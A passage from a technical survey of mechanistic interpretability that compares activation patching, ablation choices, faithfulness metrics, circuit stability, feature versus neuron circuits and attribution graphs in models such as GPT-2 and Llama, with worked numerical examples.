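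They ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by both effects. For subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one word, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For IOI it was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the latter figure fell to 0.15. Individual heads in GPT-2 small show why the rankings differ on IOI with unrelated names:

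| Head | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| An induction head | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| A duplicate token head | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| A negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The name mover ranks first by denoising but only twelfth by noising, so noising makes it look far less important than it is. Denoising instead understates the importance of the induction head, because its signal that "John" occurred twice is useless in a run where the later heads don't have "Mary" and "John" to choose between.

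Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't offer a way to correct for the interaction. Subtracting it from the noising effect would leave the denoising effect, and ranking heads by that would drop eight of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads from the top 26. Choosing more similar prompts would reduce the interaction, but with swapped names, noising ranks all four induction heads outside the top 26. Fully controlling for interactions would require testing every combination of components, which is impossible in a large model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend measuring the interaction and treating a large one as a sign that a component's score depends on the state of the rest of the model.

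However, a component's interaction doesn't show which other components are involved. Three of the backup heads that resemble name movers have negative interactions, as one would expect of redundant parts, but their effects hardly change when all the name movers are ablated. Another backup head has an interaction close to zero, yet its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Only ablating groups of heads showed these relationships.

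Groups of components can also behave in ways that no single score would predict. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is gone. Some of the damage from ablating a circuit can therefore come from what the remaining components do without it. MLP layers interact too. When the task was to complete a year with a later one, ablating the second MLP layer lowered performance by 0.37 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.52, but ablating both lowered it by 1.11, which is more than the sum.

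### The ablation is part of the task

Faithfulness tests ablate everything outside a circuit at once, so the choice of ablation can matter even more than it does for single components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed, among other things, in whether they ablated nodes or edges, which replacement values they used, and whether they ablated every token position.

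The IOI circuit's published faithfulness of 87% came from ablating nodes at specific positions by replacing their values with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score rose well above 100%, although the circuit's discoverers had described it in terms of edges. Using replacement values from another prompt instead of averages lowered the scores, as did ablating every position. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit scored the wrong name above the correct one.

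The score even depends on whether one averages before or after dividing. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. A circuit can therefore match the model on average without matching it on any prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's scores varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

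This sensitivity also affects the circuits that researchers use as answer keys when testing discovery algorithms. The most reliable answer keys should come from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so that its algorithm is known. One such model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x", and one of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens. Patching in that edge's value from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but zero ablation erases them and breaks the model. Conmy and colleagues counted this edge as part of the true circuit, but the three discovery algorithms they tested all relied on values from other inputs, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues matched the answer key to the ablation and had all three algorithms score edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

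*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* concludes that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until someone also chooses an ablation. It suggests zero ablation if you want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if you take that for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. A reader of the post pointed out that the advice about mean ablation holds only if the mean comes from similar prompts, since averages over web text would also erase the expectation of a name.

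Testing a method on compiled models, whose circuits are known, has another drawback. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interaction effects in 99 of 129 Tracr programs, so a method can do well on compiled models without being able to handle the redundancy of a trained model.

### Patching a single direction

Researchers who suspect that a concept lies along one direction v in a layer's activations can patch only that direction. If p and p′ are the dot products of v (with length 1) with the activations on the receiving and the source prompt, then

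patched activation = old activation + (p′ − p) v

Researchers often use optimisation to find the direction v whose patch best produces the intended change in output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that this method can find a direction that changes the output as intended when patched but does not affect the output that way when the model runs normally.

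For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but has no effect on later layers, so its direction is disconnected. The second would affect later layers if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on both prompts, so its direction is dormant. The source activation is (2, 0), the receiving activation is (0, 0), and v is (0.71, 0.71). The dot products with v are 1.41 and 0, so the patch adds 1.41v and produces (1, 1). The difference in the first coordinate has now changed the second from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Patching the whole activation would have produced (2, 0) and left the output unchanged.

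This can easily happen in MLP layers. They have more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so some patterns of neuron activity cancel out completely in the layer's output. These patterns can still differ between prompts, because the neurons' inputs come from the stream.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the direction that encodes which of the two names in an IOI sentence comes first in GPT-2 small. They searched both the neuron activations of the MLP in layer 8 and the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. When a patch removes more than 100%, the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit.

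| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by optimisation | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect came from the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. Patching the entire layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. Optimisation could still find an effective direction after the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests.

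They found the same illusion in GPT-2 XL's recall of facts. Patching one direction in an MLP layer could make the model give the wrong city for a landmark, although patching the whole layer did almost nothing. They also proved that for each such patch, a small edit to the layer's weights has the same effect. Successfully editing a fact in a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored that fact.

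Makelov and colleagues still consider the method sound under some conditions. They recommend patching the residual stream because it is a bottleneck, so no earlier component can influence the output by a route that avoids the patch. They also recommend checking what the direction does in the unpatched model. In their successful case, the S-inhibition heads wrote clearly different values to the direction for the two name orders.

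### How much a circuit changes with the data

A circuit usually comes from scores averaged over a sample of prompts, so another sample could produce a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how different. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, subject–verb agreement and the task of completing a year. For each combination, they created 100 datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts at random from the original dataset and allowing repeats. They then ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs by their Jaccard index:

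J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The average overlap was 0.561, about what two circuits of 100 edges would score if they shared 72. Circuits from newly generated datasets overlapped more (0.790), as did those from paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it scores above 0.8 under bootstrapping.

The instability comes partly from the model and partly from the approximation. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a typical edge varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. When edge attribution patching (EAP) was used to estimate the effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

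Settings that researchers rarely discuss also made a large difference. On the year task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct yielded a circuit of 28 edges with one group of settings and 10 with another. The two circuits shared only three edges, which gives an index of 0.086. Both disagreed with the model's output on about 20% of inputs, so neither was clearly better. Two IOI circuits had an even lower index of 0.071, but both were poor matches for the model, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of inputs, so it isn't surprising that they differed.

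Méloux and colleagues say that unstable results don't prove that a model has several equally good circuits. Larger samples and better estimates might make the results converge, and their index could miss a stable core because it counts all edges equally. They also studied only EAP and its variants. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging scores over a dataset assumes that the model processes every example in the same way. The procedure returns a single circuit even if the model uses one mechanism for half the prompts and another for the rest, in which case the average describes neither mechanism.

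### Many circuits for one behaviour

With a very small network, we can test every possible circuit instead of sampling or estimating. The following hand-built network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1.

| Neuron | Activation | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU(x − y) | 1 |
| 2 | ReLU(y − x) | 1 |
| 3 | ReLU(x + y) | 1 |
| 4 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | −2 |

The network answers 1 if the weighted sum is above 0.5. If we keep one subset of the four neurons at a time and set the others to zero, six of the 16 subsets give the right answer on all four inputs: the whole network, neurons 1 and 2, neurons 3 and 4, and the three groups of three that include neuron 4.

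The two pairs share no neurons and use different algorithms. Neurons 1 and 2 detect a difference between the inputs in either direction, while neurons 3 and 4 count the inputs and cancel the count when both are on. Both pairs are perfectly faithful, so neither is the only circuit.

Other tests don't settle the matter. When we ablate one neuron at a time, only removing neuron 4 breaks the network, because neuron 3 then gives the wrong answer when both inputs are 1. Yet the circuit made up of neurons 1 and 2 works without neuron 4. If we also require that removing the circuit breaks the network, both pairs fail, since either pair works without the other. The whole network and the three groups of three pass, which leaves four candidates and rules out the two that are easiest to understand.

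Trained networks have the same problem. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who enumerated every candidate explanation of small networks trained on toy tasks. They generally found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several interpretations that fitted a single circuit.

Finding two circuits for the same task is enough to rule out uniqueness, even though nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a large model. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two circuits keep nearly all of the model's accuracy and have few edges in common. Larger models do contain parallel mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mentions interchangeable pathways in Llama-2 7B that write the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. It also describes a more stable mechanism in Gemma 2B, where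 the circuit for subject–verb agreement is much the same in English and Spanish and relies on one direction that represents whether the subject is singular or plural.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* applies exhaustive testing to pretrained language models from three families. It limits the tests to the small group of neurons that an ordinary ablation study would report as responsible for an answer, and tests every subset of that group. Alternative subsets were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The choice of ablation also mattered, since zero ablation and replacement with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

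## Neurons or features as the nodes of a circuit

A circuit search can only return the kinds of node that the researcher put into the graph. Suppose one neuron marks a plural subject by adding 1 to each of four coordinates of the residual stream. The circuit needs one node for this signal if the nodes are neurons, but four if they are coordinates. If the nodes are SAE features, it needs one, as long as the dictionary contains the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It also needs one if the nodes are whole MLP layers, but that node includes everything else the layer does, so it will probably appear in the circuits for other tasks too.

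If a signal is spread across 50 neurons, a graph of neurons needs 50 nodes to represent it, while a graph of features may need only one. Many researchers expected most signals to be spread out this way, so they built their circuits from features.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. They then wrote each of these activations as

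x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction, b is a bias and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each active feature at each token position becomes a node, which researchers can patch or ablate like any other component. Each ε becomes an error node, so the model's output stays the same.

They tested the method on four kinds of subject–verb agreement.

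| Task | Example prompt | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have / has |

Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to reproduce half of it. But the feature circuits include error nodes, each of which is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Performance fell sharply when Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits, and fell less when they removed those of the attention and MLP layers.

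The completeness results are better evidence for features. Ablating a few feature nodes destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb, even with every error node left in place, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons.

But Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the activations they studied, whether or not a nonlinearity acts on it. Their comparison therefore shows that circuits built from features are smaller than circuits built from coordinates of the residual stream and of layer outputs. It does not show how features compare with neurons in the usual sense.

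Small circuits can also leave out much of a model's behaviour. Marks and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, and raised the threshold for including a node to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. The resulting circuit has 86 nodes and shows two routes. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. In the other, features that detect the boundary of the clause help to move this information to the end of the clause. The circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so it accounts for about a fifth of the model's behaviour on this task.

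They also used a circuit to repair a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by relying on gender. In a procedure they call SHIFT, they found a circuit of 67 features, read examples for each and ablated the 55 that seemed irrelevant to the profession. The table gives accuracies on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the classifier's answers contain no information about gender.

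| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The neurons did worse even though Marks and colleagues chose them using labels from the balanced set, and chose the features without those labels. They had planned to judge the neurons by reading examples too, but could make sense of almost none. This is one of the clearer practical successes for SAEs, because a person could find and remove an unwanted cue without data that separated it from the intended one. But the experiment involved one small model and one pair of professions, and the "neurons" were again coordinates.

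### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

One SAE feature can influence another through the MLP layers between them. These layers are nonlinear, so the strength of the influence depends on what else is active. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoided this problem by replacing the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

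a_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k contains the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output of layer ℓ. E_k is an encoder, and D_{k→ℓ} is the decoder through which features from layer k write to layer ℓ.

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only prompts on which the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%, so easy tokens don't inflate this figure. Even so, a replacement that produces a different token on half of these prompts is a poor basis for explaining the original model.

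For each prompt they study, they therefore build a local replacement model. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains, this version adds the reconstruction error back so that each layer keeps its original MLP output. It also holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed. Its output on that prompt is identical to the original model's by construction, so the agreement doesn't show that the two models work in the same way.

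An attribution graph describes this local model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = a_s × w

where a_s is the activation of s and w measures how strongly its output directions, after any movement between positions by the fixed attention, line up with the encoder direction of t. Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activation of 3 and w is 0.4. The edge then contributes 1.2 to a feature that promotes words starting with D. If that feature's other incoming edges add up to 0.5, its value before the nonlinearity is 1.7. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the explanation stops wherever it reaches one.

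The full graph can have millions of edges. An algorithm removes nodes with little direct or indirect influence on the output, which are typically about nine in ten of all nodes. On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the remaining graph has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". In the original model, reversing the sign of the features for one of these words weakened the features downstream in the graph. "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends, which the method takes as given and can't explain.

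More generally, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The researchers also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with each further layer, so a short section of a graph is more trustworthy than a long chain.

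Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contains a path of length 7 made up of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduces this path to features in layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it leaves out how Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other across layers in the ordinary transcoders' graph.

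The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. For each active feature, it adds a term proportional to

tanh(c × length of all its decoder directions joined together × activation)

where c is a constant. Suppose two layers each have to write a vector of length 1. Two separate features with activations of 1 cost 2 tanh(c), which is 1.52 if c is 1. One cross-layer feature that writes both vectors has a joint decoder length of 1.41 and costs tanh(1.41), or 0.89. If the earlier layer's input is enough to predict both outputs, training therefore favours the single feature, even if the model itself computes the second output from the first.

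Several groups have reimplemented attribution graphs. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, the open-source Circuit Tracer library supports models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B, and works with both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders.

Ameisen and colleagues also compared their features with neurons, after setting every neuron below an activation threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the thresholded neurons on the study's measures of interpretability and of how much of the computation a graph explains. Arora and colleagues object that this leaves out the simplest comparison, which is to use the same tracing method with ordinary neurons as the nodes.

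### Neuron circuits as small as feature circuits

Arora and colleagues returned to the four agreement tasks with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they averaged each node's score over 300 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural. They then kept the k highest-scoring nodes and tested the resulting circuit on 40 other pairs. A neuron at two token positions counts as two nodes. The SAE circuits could include error nodes, as in Marks and colleagues' work.

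The researchers changed two things about the earlier comparison. First, they used MLP activations, the neurons' own values, as nodes instead of the coordinates of the MLP outputs. With integrated gradients as the scoring method, this made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness and completeness.

The example at the start of this section shows the likely reason. When a neuron's activation changes, its output weights change thousands of coordinates, so a circuit of coordinates has to include many of them to preserve the neuron's effect. The scores fit this explanation. Scores for MLP activations varied more and had more extreme values, so a few high-scoring nodes accounted for more of the total. The best MLP-output nodes were also concentrated in the last two layers, while the best neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

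Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. Arora and colleagues also replaced integrated gradients with RelP to score the nodes. RelP freezes the nonlinear parts of the model as fixed multipliers. They consider integrated gradients noisy in deep models, and their version needed ten backward passes, while RelP needs one. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with SAE features. RelP also slightly improved circuits built from SAEs on MLP outputs, but not those built from SAEs on the residual stream.

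RelP may matter more for small nodes than for large ones. On the MIB benchmark, where the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the circuits it found in Llama 3.1 were on average 0.08 from perfect faithfulness. Edge attribution patching with the plain gradient also scored 0.08, and EAP-IG scored 0.10.

The main results held in several variations of the experiment. Arora and colleagues repeated it without paired prompts, scoring each neuron by its estimated effect relative to an activation of zero. Neurons still gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs, with either mean or zero ablation. On Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using integrated gradients, neurons again performed far better than MLP outputs and nearly as well as the SAEs.

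To find the edges, which show how the neurons work together, the researchers estimated the direct effect of each of the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons on the others. They needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. That is far too many for a person to read, so a circuit can be complicated even when it has few nodes.

The neurons were partly interpretable. In a 500-node circuit for agreement across a prepositional phrase, the important neurons at the subject and the preposition were mostly in middle layers and responded to whether a noun was singular or plural. Just before the verb, the important neurons were mostly in late layers and related to verb forms. Neuron 4140 in layer 17, for example, has positive activations on plural nouns in several languages.

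### From Dallas to Austin

Answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Anthropic researchers traced these steps with a cross-layer transcoder in a companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

For each question, the researchers added up the five highest logits and kept every neuron to which RelP attributed at least 0.5% of the total. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset at many token positions. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They read automatic descriptions of these neurons, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The same six categories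 had appeared in the Anthropic study, even though it used a different model and a different kind of node.

They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 1 changes nothing, 0 ablates the neurons and a negative number reverses their contribution. For every group except "state", they found a multiplier that changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, the model named the capital of a different state.

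Steering a single neuron in the "say a capital" group, number 8079 in layer 23, could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of the 50 questions. This is good evidence that the neuron contributes to the second step, because the researchers tested it on many questions and the wrong answers were of a predictable kind.

The evidence for the whole six-group diagram is weaker. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted the task, and chose a separate multiplier for each group. Steering showed that most of the groups matter, but it didn't show that these 23 neurons can produce the answer without the other 234. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons to interpret easily, and that researchers need principled ways to group them.

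### Consistency and specificity

The 12 excluded neurons point to a problem with calling a set of nodes "the circuit for a task". A node can be important for one task only because it is important for all tasks. Averaging over examples can also hide differences between the examples. Li and Subramani tested for both problems, and their results depended heavily on the type of node they used.

They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard sets of the ARC science exam. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task circuit S consists of the nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. If C_i is the circuit for example i, then

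reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

If an example's circuit has 20 nodes and 15 of them are in the task circuit, its reuse is 75%. If the examples' circuits were random, almost no node would appear in half of them, so reuse would be about zero.

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated each task's circuit and recorded the effect on every task:

specificity gap = drop on task A when its own circuit is ablated − average drop on task A when another task's circuit is ablated

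If ablating task A's circuit lowers accuracy on task A by 50 percentage points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 30 points.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP layers | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Average specificity gap | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

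Circuits of heads and MLP layers are therefore consistent but hardly specific, while neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

The high reuse of the larger components is less impressive than it looks. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 24 components. Under EAP-IG, between 20 and 24 of these were MLP layers on average, depending on the task. The circuit for almost any task in this model is therefore little more than a list of its MLP layers. Nearly every example uses these layers, so the circuit recurs across examples but isn't specific to the task. In one of the Gemma models, the Boolean logic and IOI circuits were identical.

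In Llama-3.2-3B, which has many more heads, all six task circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP layers. One of the three shared heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not another's. Except for addition, ablating a task's components damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

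Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, apart from those for the two ARC sets. They were not always useful, since ablating the neurons shared across IOI examples left accuracy on IOI unchanged. Although the circuits were mostly distinct, several tasks in Gemma 2 2B lost more than a quarter of their accuracy when a different task's neuron circuit was ablated.

### Features have the same problem

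Li and Subramani tested whether SAE features avoid this trade-off, as they might if one feature stood for something that different neurons do on different examples. They used Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope's SAEs for the residual stream. Average reuse was 9.4% for neurons and 17.3% for features, and most of the improvement came from one task. Reuse of the larger components was at least 91% on every task. The specificity gap, now measured as a share of each task's original accuracy, was 28.3% for features and 29.7% for neurons. Reuse changed little with SAEs that had four times as many features, which the researchers tried on three tasks.

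The feature circuits averaged 226 features, while the neuron circuits averaged 2,242 neurons, about ten times as many. Much of this difference comes from the set-up. Li and Subramani took 10% of all the neurons, about 24,000 per example, but only 10% of the features whose activations differed between the two prompts, or roughly 1,100 to 3,100. They also left the SAE errors in place during ablation, and in one layer these contained 53% of the variance. The result supports Arora and colleagues' view that features offer no clear advantage as nodes, but it comes from one model and one collection of SAEs.

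The scoring method can change a circuit more than the task does. For the same model and task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for heads and MLP layers and 0.16 for neurons. For heads and MLP layers, the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks had a higher index, 0.56. Part of the disagreement between methods may come from the direction of patching, because Li and Subramani computed RelP's gradients on the corrupted prompt, as in denoising, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts. Li and Subramani's main contrast between neurons and larger components is credible because it appears with both methods, but the disagreement makes any particular list of neurons hard to trust.

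### How 200 neurons can be enough

Fewer than one in twenty of the neurons in an example's circuit typically belong to the task circuit, yet 200 neurons can handle a whole agreement task. These results are compatible, mainly because they come from circuits of very different sizes. In Li and Subramani's models, the top 10% is between about 23,000 and 35,000 neurons per example. Even if the same 200 neurons were the most important ones on every example, they would make up less than 1% of each circuit, so reuse could be tiny although the neurons that matter most never change. Many of the other thousands probably have scores close to zero, so small differences between prompts can move them in or out of the circuit.

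The neurons that do recur have a large effect for their number. Under EAP-IG, ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating an equally large random set, by an average of 49 percentage points when each drop is measured as a share of original accuracy. These task circuits contained hundreds or thousands of neurons, so they don't confirm that 200 would be enough for the six tasks.

Averaging scores across prompts also affects which neurons are chosen. Suppose neuron A has scores of 8, 0, 0 and 0 on four prompts, and neuron B has a score of 1 on each. Arora and colleagues' method ranks A above B, because A's average is 2 and B's is 1. Li and Subramani's method excludes A, which is important on only a quarter of the prompts, and keeps B if a score of 1 is high enough for the top 10%. A circuit chosen by average score can therefore work well across a dataset without being the circuit for any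 single prompt in it.

The agreement task is also unusually uniform. Every pair of prompts within a task follows the same template, and the model only has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. The same few neurons could distinguish singular from plural whatever the nouns are. IOI sentences also follow a template, but the correct name varies. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 SAE features that IOI examples shared, Gemma 2 2B still got every answer right. When they ablated each example's own top features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

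The faithfulness test further reduces what the 200 neurons have to do. Arora and colleagues' mean ablation preserves whatever the sentences have in common, such as the expectation of a verb. The attention layers run as usual because they aren't part of a graph of neurons. The 200 neurons therefore only have to supply the difference between singular and plural. Measuring reuse on the agreement prompts, with 200 neurons per example instead of 10% of the model, would show whether the same neurons supply that difference each time.

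## Whether a single neuron has one job

Researchers can build a small circuit from neurons without knowing what any of them does, but to understand the circuit they also have to describe each neuron. This is much easier if each neuron has only one job. Most of the field stopped expecting that and turned to SAE features. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) says that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

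Two groups challenged this view in late 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an essay by its researcher Nick Cammarata in October and a more technical companion article by Tigges and colleagues, with Cammarata as a co-author, in November. Later that month, Shone and Dunlap published two articles from the Anthropic Fellows Program. They break the case against neurons into three premises:

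- A single neuron activates on many unrelated inputs.
- The way a model represents a concept changes from layer to layer.
- Some computations, such as recalling a fact, are spread over many neurons.

If all three hold, it is hard to interpret one neuron, to relate neurons in different layers, or to edit a fact.

### Neurons that activate on unrelated inputs

A lot of evidence supports the first premise. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, and the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata also mentions a project he started at OpenAI, which in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

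*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trained classifiers to detect a feature of a text, such as its language, from the activations of k neurons, and varied k. If one neuron does as well as a hundred, the model may have a neuron for that feature. In early layers, many features needed a combination of neurons, while middle layers had some neurons that seemed dedicated to a single feature. But a good one-neuron classifier doesn't show that the neuron has one job. A neuron that activates on both French text and recipes would detect French perfectly in a test set without recipes.

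Shone and Dunlap reply that one should also look at what a neuron contributes. A neuron can add or subtract only one vector, and they ask whether that vector stands for a single concept, as it does for the "John" neuron in Llama.

They read the vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one fixed linear map per layer. Researchers use this map to find which concepts a vector makes the model more likely to put into words.

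The averaging can hide what a vector does in a particular context. If a vector raises the logit of "John" by 2 in half of contexts and lowers it by 2 in the rest, its average effect is zero. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, also found that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. They improved the readouts by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate Jacobian to each and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor results.

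With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is useful for learning what a neuron is doing on a given token, but a neuron can have two jobs without doing both at once. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on French text, where adding a vector promotes French words, and −5 on recipes, where subtracting the same vector promotes ingredient names. The neuron never contributes both concepts at once, so this method would not detect that it has two jobs.

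### The same vector in different layers

If a model represented "John" along one direction in layer 10 and a different one in layer 20, knowing what a neuron in layer 10 writes would tell us little about how layer 20 uses it. Shone and Dunlap trace this worry to four studies from 2023 to 2025. A neuron's contribution stays in the residual stream, but a layer in between could copy the concept into a new direction, and later neurons might read only the copy.

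Shone and Dunlap tested whether a neuron's output means the same thing in different layers by moving outputs from one layer to another. If a vector from layer 10 raises the logit of "John" by 0.5, and has a similar effect when added at layer 20, its meaning hasn't changed. They conclude that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This makes it easier to compare the outputs of neurons in different layers, though it doesn't show that later neurons respond to the concept in the same way.

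### Facts that many neurons share

Shone and Dunlap accept that facts are distributed across neurons. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap argue that a person can still understand how the model recalls it.

A fact can be distributed across many neurons and still be readable in each of them. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the logit of "Paris" when a prompt asks for the capital of France, together giving it a lead of 10 over any other city. Removing one neuron reduces the lead to 9.9, so the model still answers "Paris". Yet each neuron could have a clear label, such as "France" or "say a capital". The 257 neurons in Arora and colleagues' circuit for the Dallas question are a real example.

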